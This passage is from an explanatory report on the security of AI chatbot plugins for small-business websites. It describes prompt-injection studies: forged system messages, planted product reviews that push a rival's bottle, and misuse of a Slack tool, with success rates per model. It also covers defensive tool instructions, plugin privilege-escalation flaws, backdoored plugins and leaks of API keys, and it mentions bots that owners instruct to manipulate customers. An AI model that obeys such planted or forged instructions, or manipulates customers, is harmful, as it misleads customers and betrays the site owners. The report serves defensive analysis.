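| | Strict | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, bans coding | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write a program | Loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, bans coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Loose | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| | Strict | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Strict, bans coding | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The system column covers only OpenAI's five models, because Anthropic's and Google's models accept one system message per request and a plugin that passes on a forged second one usually gets an error. The columns therefore average over different models, but the label matters just as much within OpenAI's five. With the loose prompt, those five wrote the program 98% of the time under the system label, 52% under the assistant label and never under the user label. Anthropic's and Google's restriction blocks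 forged system messages for every plugin that uses their models, although an attacker can still forge the bot's own replies.

Stricter prompts worked well against the request for a program but did nothing to protect the Slack tool, probably because posting notes is part of the bot's job and a ban on unrelated tasks doesn't cover it. The attacker changes only what the bot posts, when and where. Those details are in a separate block of instructions for the tool, which the stricter prompts didn't change. In the system column, misuse of the tool rose from 30% to 60%, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 account for the whole increase, so this is weak evidence that strict prompts make things worse.

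The Slack tool's results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the user label, and so no fault in the plugin, the attack worked every time on Google's three models and on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3.5, but almost never on the other seven. For this attack, a shop's choice of model mattered more than how it worded the prompt.

The researchers then tested the planted review, a comment on a product page that told the bot to search the web for a rival brand of bottle and show the customer the results. The attack worked 6% to 13% of the time, depending on the system prompt, when the plugin put the retrieved text in the tool role. It worked 32% to 41% of the time when the plugin added the text to the end of the system prompt. At least three of the plugins add it there, and the most popular one probably does too.

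More advanced models can be more vulnerable to this attack. With the loose prompt and the review in the system prompt, the attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 nine times out of ten, but only once when the same text was in the tool role. Against OpenAI's o4-mini, it succeeded all ten times in the system prompt and never in the tool role. It never succeeded in the system prompt against GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are smaller or older. Kaya and colleagues think the more advanced models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. An owner who upgrades the model without changing the plugin might therefore make the bot less safe.

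These percentages are more useful for comparing set-ups than for predicting what happens on a real site. The researchers wrote five versions of each attack and kept the one that worked best on a few of the models, but they didn't try to develop stronger attacks, as a determined attacker would.

### Do newer models close the gap?

The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors resist injection much better when the labels are right. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept rewriting a low-ranking message until GPT-5-Mini broke a high-ranking instruction. A short program checked each reply, so the training did not depend on anyone's judgement of what counted as obedience. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human attackers. But when the system and developer messages conflicted,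 the model made the right choice 86% of the time both before and after the training.

OpenAI's larger models score higher still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 99.99% against users who try to override higher-ranking instructions. The rate against instructions hidden in outside content is 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such rates are not the probability of a breach in a live product. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by an outside company, Gray Swan.

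Tests by outsiders still find many failures. *INFUSE*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), tested 19 models on computer tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in files and program output. The attacks worked 19.6% of the time on average, and from 3.2% to 41.9% of the time depending on the model. The average is a poor guide to the best models, because the set included some small or old ones as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers succeeded against all 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Both studies tested agents that could do far more than a shop's chatbot can.

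None of this fixes a plugin's labels. OpenAI's tests put the attacker's words in the user's message or in outside content, where the model has learned to distrust them. Guo and colleagues did include attacks that imitate a system message, but they put the imitation inside a message with a lower-ranking label. A plugin that accepts forged histories lets the attacker put the real label on a forged message. More training in the hierarchy could then make the model obey the forgery more reliably, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4 and the planted review.

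Correct labels are still not a complete defence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models internally represent the role of a text, and found that text written in a user's style still registered largely as a user's even when the whole conversation was under the tool label. The style of a planted review can therefore give it some authority even when the plugin labels it correctly.

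### Testing models and testing chatbots

Even if a model resists 99.99% of attacks, a buyer can't assume that a chatbot built on it does too. Neumann and Singh (2026) explain why in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They use the term "cascade" for the way components in a supply chain change one another's effects.

In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they are feeling overwhelmed. One component adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model replies as if the employee were in crisis. The passing remark ends up as a formal report, even though each component did roughly what its maker built it to do.

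Neumann and Singh find that most audits examine either a model on its own or a finished application from the outside. Model audits miss what other companies add later, while application audits may catch a bad result but usually can't identify its cause, which leaves it unclear what to repair. In the case of the planted review, Claude Sonnet 4 would have looked fairly safe in tests that put outside text in the tool role. A customer testing the shop's bot would have seen it recommend a rival's bottle and might have blamed the model, but the fault was in a few lines of plugin code that control where retrieved text goes.

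Neumann and Singh argue from concepts and earlier research and don't measure a cascade themselves. The water-bottle experiments come close to measuring one, because they keep the model and the attack the same and change only what the plugin does. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also show that attack success varied with the deployment. As VentureBeat reported in 2026, an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

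Testing every combination would be impractical, since the 17 plugins, 11 models and three system prompts already make 561 before anyone switches on a tool. A single plugin maker has far fewer to test, because most customers stay close to a template and the most popular plugin had only four main templates. If its maker offered ten models, 40 tests would cover the basic set-up of roughly three-quarters of its customers' bots, and it would have to repeat them only when a template, a model or its own code changed. The practice couldn't run such tests, and the model provider doesn't know the plugin's code.

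A chatbot could pass every injection test and still harm customers, because the instruction hierarchy protects the deployer's instructions, even harmful ones. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies bots whose owner has told them to manipulate the customer, who sees only fluent advice. The researchers built a set of 15 models from five families to test whether an outside auditor can detect such instructions from the replies alone. Better resistance to injection would presumably make it harder for a customer to talk these bots out of their instructions.

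### What plugin makers and site owners changed

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight affected plugins about the forged conversations. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its own server, where visitors can't alter the messages, and introduced stricter prompt templates. The maker of the most popular WordPress plugin replied that a repair was "a delicate balance" because some customers' set-ups depend on changing messages. It added a warning to its logs but left the fault in place. Kaya and colleagues report no fix from the other six.

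Still, one company's fix covered most of the affected sites. In April 2025, about 13,300 sites used one of the eight plugins, and about 7,600 of them used the plugin that had been fixed by its maker. That plugin is a hosted service, so the site owners probably didn't have to do anything to get the fix.

Plugin makers handled the problem of planted reviews worse. The researchers warned the makers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had acted when the paper appeared. The study also found a plugin that called OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, exposing the owner's API key to anyone who looked. It was active on more than 130 sites, and its maker had only partly fixed the problem after two warnings. These failures can't all be explained by a lack of attention from security researchers, who had already reported more than ten conventional flaws in each of the two most popular WordPress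 plugins, yet the forged conversations went unnoticed for nearly two years.

Site owners did much less, and they could do less. No setting would have made the plugin check a returned conversation. They could have written stricter prompts, but 31% of the recovered prompts were exact copies of a template, and most of the others added only details like a name, an address or a tone of voice. About 5% told the bot to collect personal details from visitors, which then also reach the plugin maker and the model provider. Nearly all the prompts told the bot to refuse unrelated questions, because the templates included that line.

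### Two cheap defences

The standard way for a plugin to prevent forged conversations is to keep the history on a server or sign each message. To sign a message, the server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text, then sends the code to the browser with the message. When the browser returns the conversation, the server rejects any message whose code doesn't match its text. A visitor can still edit a message but can't produce a valid code for the new text without the key.

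For the other problems, Kaya and colleagues developed two defences that they thought small plugin makers might adopt. One is UGCBuster, a program that finds the parts of a page that visitors wrote. It groups the text by its position in the page's code and asks a language model which groups look like comments, judging by signs such as usernames, dates and ratings. The site's owner can then keep those parts out of the bot's store of text. In a test on three pages from each of ten shops, UGCBuster found all the visitor-written parts and wrongly flagged only one other. It cost about five cents a page, or $10 for a shop with 200 product pages. However, removing those parts means the bot can no longer tell customers what other buyers thought of a product.

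The other defence uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for each tool. The new instructions tell the bot to ignore any text that tries to change how it uses the tool and, for the Slack tool, to post only in the channel the owner chose. Attack success fell by between 40% and 75%. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with protective instructions for their computer agents. The success rate of a set of particularly effective attacks fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models also became worse at their ordinary work.

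After a 75% reduction, an attack that used to work every time still works one time in four. The symposium's reviewers also noted that it is unclear how well either defence would work against attackers who adapt to it. For the Slack tool, the plugin's code could do better by accepting only the channel the owner had chosen, whatever channel the model specified. The dental practice's server could likewise refuse to cancel an appointment unless the request included the code from that patient's confirmation email.

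## Who repairs faults in AI plugins, and how fast?

A fix to a plugin protects a site only after the site installs the version that contains it. Before that, someone has to find the fault and report it to the plugin's maker, who then has to write and release the fix. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin from Meow Apps with more than 100,000 active installations, is an example that security researchers have examined closely. Between June 2025 and May 2026, they disclosed three serious flaws in its MCP features, which let AI agents operate a website. Each flaw could let an attacker become an administrator, who can change anything on the site.

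### Three missing checks

WordPress gives every account a role. Subscribers, who have the lowest role, can do little more than edit their profiles, and sites that let customers register often give them this role. The AI Engine plugin's MCP module has commands for creating users and changing their roles, so only administrators should be able to reach it. But versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 checked only that the user was logged in, according to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025), so a subscriber could become an administrator. Some owners had set a bearer token, a secret string that admits whoever presents it, but the plugin still admitted any logged-in user whose request contained no token.

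Attackers could exploit the second flaw without an account. AI Engine has a "No-Auth URL" option, which puts the bearer token in the web address that an agent calls. WordPress sites publish a list of such addresses, and the plugin's code did not exclude this one, so anyone could read the token there. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) shows that the fix added one setting to the code.

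The third flaw involved OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise a program without giving it their password. Version 3.4.9 checked that an OAuth token was valid but not that its owner was an administrator, according to Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026). A subscriber with a valid token could use the administrator's commands.

The table identifies each flaw by its number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

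| Flaw | Who could attack | Setting that exposed the site | Maker informed | Fix released | Flaw made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5071 | Any logged-in user | MCP module on | 21 May 2025 | 18 June 2025 | June 2025 |
| CVE-2025-11749 | Anyone | "No-Auth URL" on | 14 October 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| CVE-2026-8719 | Any logged-in user | MCP server on | Not published | 16 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 |

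The first two settings are off by default, so most of the 100,000 sites were probably never at risk from those flaws. The exposed sites would have included those whose agencies use AI agents for maintenance, because an agency has to switch MCP on at every client site it manages this way.

Wordfence, which sells security software for WordPress, found the first flaw itself. Jordy Meow, the plugin's developer, replied within an hour but took four weeks to release the fix. An outside researcher reported the second flaw to Wordfence one day after it appeared. Wordfence took ten days to confirm it and tell Meow, who then released a fix within five days. Wordfence's paying customers got a firewall rule against the second flaw on 15 October. Users of its free version got the rule on 14 November, ten days after the flaw became public.

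Wordfence's notices don't give the number of sites that installed each fix. Figures for another plugin suggest that this number can be low. In September 2026, a flaw in the site-copying plugin All-in-One WP Migration still left 3.25 million sites exposed, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-19949 Leaves Millions of WordPress Sites Running Vulnerable Plugin Versions*.

Attackers seem to have taken little interest in AI Engine's leaked tokens. About eleven months after the disclosure, Wordfence's entry for the flaw, *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* (2025), recorded two blocked attacks in 24 hours. The most attacked WordPress flaw in early 2026, in the SureTriggers plugin, drew about 114,000 blocked requests a day. That flaw came from a missing check for an empty value, much like the missing-token fault in AI Engine.

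### Why the same fault returned

The June 2025 repair required an administrator's role for ordinary logins. The repaired code, which Wordfence printed, already had a separate OAuth branch that identified the token's owner and admitted the request without checking the owner's role. The May 2026 flaw was this missing role check. Wordfence lists only version 3.4.9 as affected, so the branch was probably inactive in earlier versions. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* (2026), an AI-written analysis, also dates OAuth support to 3.4.9, and the faulty line it quotes matches the one from 2025.

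The plugin had several entry points, and each needed its own permission check. According to ZeroPath, the 2026 repair moved the check for OAuth into one function, which runs when a user authorises an agent and again whenever the agent uses its token. The second check disables any tokens that subscribers obtained before the update.

On 1 August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15988* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another fault in the authorisation step. An attacker who tricked an administrator into clicking a link could create a new administrator account. In late October, Wordfence listed another way to get an administrator's account, through the registration of OAuth clients, the programs that ask for access.

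Wordfence lists 18 flaws in AI Engine from 30 July to 30 October 2026, about one every five days. Fifteen of them scored below 7 on the usual ten-point severity scale. The count partly reflects how many people look for flaws, since Wordfence pays for reports (the researcher who found the token leak received $2,145). A chatbot plugin may have no recorded flaws because no researcher has examined it.

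Missing permission checks are also common in plugins without AI. They were the largest class in Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), with 753 of the 2,738 vulnerabilities it recorded in the first quarter of 2026. WordPress supplies functions for checking roles, but each plugin's developer has to call them in the right places. A missing check is more serious in an MCP server, where one check can guard many powerful commands, than in an ordinary plugin, where it might expose a single function, such as deleting an image.

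### What the five-hour figure measures

Patchstack, another WordPress security company, counted 11,334 new vulnerabilities across WordPress in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Plugins accounted for 91% of them and themes, which control a site's appearance, for 9%. WordPress itself had six, all low priority. According to Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026), 46% of the vulnerabilities had no fix when they became public.

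The same report gives a "weighted median" of five hours to first exploitation among the most heavily attacked flaws. Patchstack measured from when it gave its customers a rule against a flaw, which it does at disclosure, to the first attack it observed. It gave more weight to flaws with more attacks.

Weighting by number of attacks can change the median a lot. Suppose attackers first try flaw A after four hours, flaw B after three days and flaw C after three weeks. The ordinary median is three days, but if A draws 90% of the attacks, the weighted median is four hours. Patchstack also counted only the flaws that together drew about 95% of the attacks it saw, which excludes flaws that nobody attacked. Before weighting, about half of the high-impact flaws drew an attack within 24 hours.

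Five hours is therefore a reasonable estimate of how soon attackers start on the flaws they favor most, but a poor guide to when they will reach a particular dental practice. Patchstack calls it the time to "mass exploitation", but the measurement ends at the first attempt on any one customer's site. Patchstack sells automatic protection to hosts and site owners, so it benefits from its conclusion that they can't rely on updates. Its method still seems sound for estimating how soon attacks begin.

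Wordfence counted 23.7% more vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. Its total is close to Patchstack's 2025 average of about 2,830 a quarter, but the companies keep separate databases, so comparing their totals can't show a trend. At the end of the quarter, 747 vulnerabilities, about 27% of Wordfence's total, had no fix. This is lower than Patchstack's 46% at least partly because Wordfence counted later, after many makers had had extra weeks to act. The companies also rate danger differently. Patchstack considered 17% of its flaws likely targets for mass attacks, while Wordfence put about 6% in its "high threat" class. By either measure, most updates are not emergencies, but the practice can't easily tell which updates are urgent.

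### The agency's next maintenance visit

Suppose a flaw in the practice's chatbot plugin becomes public and a fix is released at the same time. If it is one of the flaws attackers target most, the first attacks may begin five hours later. The agency updates its clients' sites once a month, and the next update is due in 19 days.

If disclosures come at random times, the chance that an update falls within the first five hours after a disclosure is five hours divided by the interval between updates.

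| Interval between updates | Average wait | Chance of an update within five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 21% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 42% |

The last row shows roughly what WordPress's own automatic updates can achieve, since a site normally checks for new versions twice a day. Weekly visits take the agency about four times as much work as monthly ones and hardly improve its chances of updating in time.

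A head start helps much more. Meow released the fix for the token leak 16 days before Wordfence published the flaw. An agency that visited monthly had about a 53% chance of installing the fix before publication, and one that visited weekly was certain to install it. The third flaw became public on the day its fix was released, so agencies had no head start.

Attackers can compare an update with the old code to find the flaw it repaired, which leaves users less time to install it before attacks begin. In July 2026, Patchstack saw attacks on a critical flaw in WordPress itself 90 minutes after the repaired version came out, as Rafaela (2026) reported in *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*.

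In June 2026, WordPress.org, which runs the official plugin directory, announced in *Protect The Shire* (2026) that it would hold new plugin releases for up to 24 hours before automatic updates delivered them, so that reviewers could look for malicious code. Rafaela, who works for Patchstack, measured a typical wait of about 24.4 hours at first and 6.8 hours from 16 July. Fixes for known flaws waited as long as any other release. Over 17 days, the delay applied to 81 such fixes, for 79 plugins with about 9.9 million installations in total. Rafaela looked for attacks on these flaws during the waits and found none, although even the 6.8-hour wait is longer than the five-hour median.

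An agency that updates every hour still has nothing to install for the 46% of flaws that have no fix at disclosure. It can switch off the exposed feature or deactivate the plugin, which leaves the practice without its chatbot for a while. A firewall at the host may block some attacks. All of these measures require someone to read the disclosure, and a practice without technical staff is unlikely to read it.

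### Faults that an update does not cure

Some sites stay open to attack even when they update quickly. The fix for AI Engine's token leak stopped new leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a token could keep using it until the owner changed it. An agency with forty exposed clients first has to learn that the update wasn't enough. If changing each token then takes ten minutes, changing all forty takes almost seven hours.

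Other plugins never get an update because their makers have stopped working on them. WordPress.org can close such a plugin to new downloads, but the copies already on websites keep running. Attackers also keep targeting old flaws. Six of the ten flaws that Patchstack's customers saw attacked most in 2025 dated from 2023 or 2024. An abandoned chatbot plugin may appear to the practice to be working normally, because it keeps answering patients as long as the model provider accepts its requests.

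A maker who loses interest in a plugin can also sell it. Essential Plugin, a business with more than 30 WordPress plugins, went up for sale in late 2024 after its revenue fell by 35% to 45%. A buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) puts the combined installations at 400,000, so the buyer paid between 25 cents and $2.50 for each one.

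Austin Ginder, who maintains WordPress sites for clients, reconstructed what followed the sale in anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026). The new owner's first release, in August 2025, added 191 lines to a countdown-timer plugin, including a backdoor (code that gives an attacker hidden access). The release notes mentioned only a compatibility check. The backdoor did nothing until April 2026, when it began downloading code that inserted spam only Google's search crawler could see, so the sites looked normal to their owners.

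WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins on 7 April and forced a repaired version onto sites the next day. That version disabled the backdoor but did not remove the code the attacker had already added to wp-config.php, one of a site's main settings files. Ginder found this code when a client reported a security notice in its WordPress dashboard and he audited the site. His daily backups showed that the file had grown from 3,345 to 9,540 bytes within a day. He found the company's plugins on 22 of his clients' sites. An agency that skipped the audit might have seen the successful update and assumed its clients' sites were clean.

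### When the update carries the attack

Installing updates quickly did not protect against the Essential Plugin backdoor, because the backdoor arrived in an update. Ginder cites a similar case from 2017, in which a buyer paid $15,000 for a plugin with 200,000 installations and used it to spread advertisements for payday loans.

The largest historical study is *Mistrust Plugins You Must* (Ranjita Pai Kasturi and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2022). It examined backups of more than 400,000 web servers, going back to 2012, and found 47,337 malicious plugins on 24,931 websites. Some came from legitimate marketplaces, some were pirated copies, and many were harmless plugins that attackers infected after installation. More than 94% were still active when the study ended. The study predates AI chatbot plugins, but these come through the same marketplaces and have the same access to the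 site.

WordPress.org's delay addresses this kind of attack by giving several AI models and a malware scanner time to examine the changes in each release. *Automated security review for plugin releases* (2026), a post by WordPress.org's Plugins Team, reports that on 28 July 2026 the scan flagged a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 installations, and that no site received it through the update system. Wordfence had also spotted the backdoor, and the team closed the plugin 26 minutes after Wordfence's warning. In September, WordPress.org began blocking high-risk releases automatically, according to Pogorelec's *WordPress adds automated security checks to block risky plugin releases* (2026). Sites keep the previous version until the maker publishes an acceptable one.

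The system soon faced a real attack. On 22 November an intruder used the official publishing account of the French company WP Connect to add backdoors to six plugins with more than 3,600 installations. WordPress.org stopped the releases before automatic updates could deliver them (Lazzaroni, 2026, *WP Connect*).

However, the review covers only code that passes through WordPress.org, and many plugins also load material from their makers' servers. In June 2026 attackers tampered with a script loaded this way, putting up to 1.2 million sites at risk (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Popular WordPress Plugins to Deploy Backdoors*). In August they poisoned a data feed and gained access to sites without changing any plugin files (Mascellino, 2026, *WordPress Plugins Compromised Without a Single File Change*).

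Paid plugins usually come straight from their makers too. For two days in October, attackers put malware into downloads of Rank Math PRO, a search-optimisation plugin (Arghire, 2026, *Rank Math PRO WordPress Plugin Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*). Updating to a clean version could leave the malware's backdoor in place (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Malicious Rank Math PRO Update Could Leave WordPress Sites Backdoored*).

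### One breach, hundreds of customers

Site owners who use a hosted chatbot avoid most of this maintenance because the company that runs it repairs the service on its own servers. The maker of the most popular chatbot plugin did this when it stopped forged conversations on about 7,600 sites. But a break-in at the hosting company can also affect every customer.

Salesloft, a maker of sales software, owned Drift, a chatbot for company websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, a customer-database service. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many of those accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). Google's researchers later said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

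Mandiant, which Google owns, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens, which no update on the customers' side would have prevented. Several victims, including Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. This protected every customer at once from further theft by that route, but each AI Engine owner had to change a leaked token separately.

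Hosting concentrates the risk of a break-in. Suppose 700 businesses that run their own chatbot software each have a 1% chance of a break-in every year, and a company that hosts the software for all 700 also has a 1% chance. An average of seven businesses a year are affected in both cases, but with hosting, it is none in most years and all 700 in about one year in a hundred. Each business faces the same odds either way, but after a break-in at the hosting company it would have to compete with 699 others for help. A company that holds 700 customers' tokens is also a more attractive target, so its chance of a break-in may well be higher than 1% unless it spends more on security.

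Cancelling the tokens could not recover the copied data, which included customers' support messages. Cloudflare searched its own stolen records for passwords and keys, found 104 of its API tokens and replaced them all. To do the same, a dental practice would need a copy of everything its patients had typed into the chatbot and someone with time to read it.

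## What can a website platform or host do that a site owner cannot?

On Friday 17 July 2026, WordPress repaired a flaw in its own code that let a stranger take over a site without a password. The flaw, known as wp2shell, did not depend on a plugin or a mistake by the owner. According to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, the security company Searchlight Cyber found the flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it affected every version of WordPress released since December 2025. The dental practice couldn't have written the repair and probably wouldn't have installed it that Friday. WordPress therefore used a forced update, in which the software's maintainer installs a security fix on users' sites without waiting for them to act.

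WordPress had also warned hosts and content delivery networks (companies that relay website traffic) so that they could block the attack before it reached a site. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that this protected the vast majority of sites even before the updates went out. He probably overstated the protection, because UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports Patchstack's finding that attackers could evade nearly every firewall rule published in the first hours.

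Attackers started the same day. Wordfence saw the first probe at 23:29 UTC and the first clear attack on a site's database 13 minutes later (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). Researchers worked out the flaw from the repaired code, and working attack programs circulated over the weekend. An agency that didn't check its email until Monday morning would have missed all of this.

### How far the forced update reached

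The largest public measurement suggests slower progress than Mullenweg's post does. On 20 July, three days after the release, Censys, a company that scans the internet, detected about 62.8 million WordPress installations. Of the 15.9 million that displayed their version number, about 7.74 million, or 49%, had a version vulnerable to the full attack, including 5.11 million on 7.0.1, the release just before the repaired 7.0.2. Roughly 865,000 more had a version with only the database half of the flaw.

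That leaves about 7.3 million with a safe version. Some had the update, and others ran versions too old to contain the flaw. So among sites that displayed a version and needed the update, at most 46% showed an updated version. The true figure may have been higher, because a scan of the whole internet takes time and some readings may predate the update. Owners who hide their version number may also look after their sites more carefully.

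Wiz, a cloud security company, found faster progress among organisations. Expert Insights' *WordPress Force-Pushes Fix For WP2Shell* reports that 60% of those running WordPress had at least one vulnerable copy when the flaw became public, and about 25% had one on a server open to the internet. Both shares roughly halved within 24 hours. The organisations Wiz can examine probably have technical staff, so we can infer little from these figures about a four-chair dental practice.

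The delay seems to have harmed few sites. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts, but the company's clean-up team did not see the surge in compromised sites that usually follows a serious flaw. Wordfence sells clean-ups, so it has no obvious reason to play down the damage. It credits the forced updates, the firewall rules and the early discovery of the flaw, which had been in WordPress for only two major releases. Sites still running a version older than 6.8 did not have the flaw.

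### Sites that forced updates miss

A forced update fails where WordPress can't change its own files, such as when developers publish a site's code from a separate repository or a host locks the files. The University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned that sites in two of the university's hosting environments "will NOT be auto-updated".

It is less clear whether forced updates reach sites whose owners have switched automatic updates off. Eye Security (2026) warned that they don't reliably do so, but had not tested this. In *Wp2shell y la actualización forzada* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish web professional reported that clients with updates switched off woke up to find version 7.0.2 installed anyway. Both could be right, since there are several ways to switch updates off and a forced update may override only some of them. The Spanish post calls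 the forced update necessary but opaque.

Even specialists can miss a failed update. BerryPress makes a plugin that protects logins, but its own website was still running 7.0.1 when attackers got in. BerryPress' *Our Experience with the wp2shell Exploit* describes finding an unfamiliar administrator account and then several fake plugins that preserved the attackers' access. It doesn't explain why the site had missed the update.

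The power to change millions of sites at once is dangerous if an attacker gains it. Wordfence's *Hacking 27% of the Web via WordPress Auto-Update* describes a past flaw in WordPress.org's update server that might have let an attacker send malware to as much as 27% of the web. Mistakes spread the same way. After a security release went badly in March 2026, members of the WordPress Security Team reviewed their process in Make WordPress' *WordPress 6.9.2 retrospective* (2026), partly to keep users' trust in small releases.

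Forcing the update for wp2shell was easy to justify, because attackers needed no password and began within hours. Forcing a fix to a faulty default prompt in a chatbot plugin would be harder to justify, because it could overwrite instructions that the practice had written on purpose, such as its own out-of-hours number.

### One key for every plugin

WordPress 7.0, released in May 2026, moved part of the connection between plugins and AI models into the platform. Any plugin can call a model through its AI Client, which is shared code. Site owners enter one API key for each model provider on a new settings page called Connectors, and every plugin that uses the AI Client can then call that provider's models at the owner's expense. Three providers are built in, and plugins can add others, as the developer gziolo explains in *Connectors*.

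This saves the agency some work, because it can replace a leaked key once instead of searching through each plugin's settings. A host or agency can also remove a connector from the screen with a few lines of code, so it could steer all its clients to one model provider.

However, WordPress leaves these keys unencrypted and has no permissions that limit which plugins can read a key. Even before Connectors, a malicious plugin could read a key that another plugin had saved in the site's database, because all the plugins on a site run as parts of one program and share that database. Connectors makes the key easier to find because every site saves it under the same setting name.

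A key's safety therefore depends on plugins that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a site has 20 plugins and each has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that exposes the database (an invented figure). If the flaws are independent, the key has about a 33% chance of being exposed in a year (1 − 0.98²⁰).

*Introduce a System to Store, Access, and Permit Use of External API*, a 2024 proposal by Kpudlo, would let site owners approve or deny each plugin's use of a stored key, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. It was still awaiting review in spring 2026. Such permissions could stop a legitimate but wasteful plugin from running up the practice's bill, but a malicious plugin could still take the key straight from the database.

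### Would encryption help?

WordPress developers discussed encrypting API keys in ticket 64789, *Security audit for API key storage on the Connectors screen*, which gziolo opened about two months before version 7.0 came out. A developer who posts as johnbillion objected that WordPress has nowhere safe to keep the encryption key. If it used one of the secrets in the site's configuration file, an owner who changed that secret, or copied the site to a server with different secrets, could no longer decrypt the API keys. Another developer, flixos90, agreed and added that encryption doesn't help once a malicious plugin gets into the site. WordPress has to decrypt the API key to use it, and a plugin inside the same program can do so too.

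Encrypting API keys helps when attackers get only the database, for example from a stolen backup. With wp2shell, attackers could reach only the database on version 6.8, so encryption would have protected any API key in it as long as the encryption key was stored elsewhere. On version 7.0, they could become administrators and run their own code, so encryption would have helped the owner very little.

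The most worrying scenario in the ticket came from a contributor called dpknauss, who pointed out that anyone with general permission to change the site's settings can replace the API key with one from their own account. The chatbot keeps working, but patients' messages now go through the account of the person who swapped the key, who may be able to read them and can later put the old key back. WordPress doesn't alert anyone to the swap, although it does send a notice when someone changes a user's email address. Dpknauss suggested notifying administrators of a new key and creating a separate permission for managing connectors. Both seem like less work than encryption, and neither raises johnbillion's problem of where to keep a secret.

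Before version 7.0 came out, the developers moved the ticket to "Future Release". They did make one small fix that masks the keys on a little-known settings page, as recorded in WordPress Trac, the project's bug tracker. On 30 June, the project's separate AI plugin added an optional experimental feature that encrypts the keys. In October, the developer ericmann proposed a general system for storing secrets that would keep the encryption key out of the database and let hosts connect their own storage. *WordPress 7.0.1 Maintenance Release* (2026) gave 19 August as the planned date for version 7.1. Two months after that date, the ticket was still open and the new system was not yet protecting the keys.

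### Reviews, defaults and filters

WordPress.org also decides which plugins its directory offers. Human reviewers examine each new plugin, but until June 2026 later versions went straight to users by default. In *Protect The Shire*, Mullenweg wrote that after the first review, a plugin maker was told, in effect, "you're on your own". The directory was then receiving more than 3,000 code changes a day. According to webhosting.today (2026), plugin makers had been able to opt into a delay for new versions since August 2025, and in June 2026 the delay became the default for all of them.

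The automated review that runs during the delay gives each release a risk score. *Automated Security Review*, WordPress.org's guide for plugin makers, explains that an accidental vulnerability can score as high as deliberate malware because the danger to sites is the same. The review could therefore catch a missing permission check like those in AI Engine. But it analyses the changes in each release, and many faults in AI plugins are old, so it may not flag them. The chatbot plugins that accepted forged conversations, for example, had done so for nearly two years.

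WordPress.org could deal with that through a directory rule requiring every listed chatbot plugin to keep conversations on a server or sign them. It could refuse new versions of plugins that don't comply, though copies already on websites would keep running.

The AI Client is another place to add controls, because many plugins send their requests through it. WordPress could use it to reject a second system message, as Anthropic's and Google's models already do, or to limit how many requests a site sends in an hour. A host or agency could log which plugin made each call. These measures would not cover a plugin that contacts the model with its own code, or a hosted chatbot like Chatbase's.

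### What a distribution can set in advance
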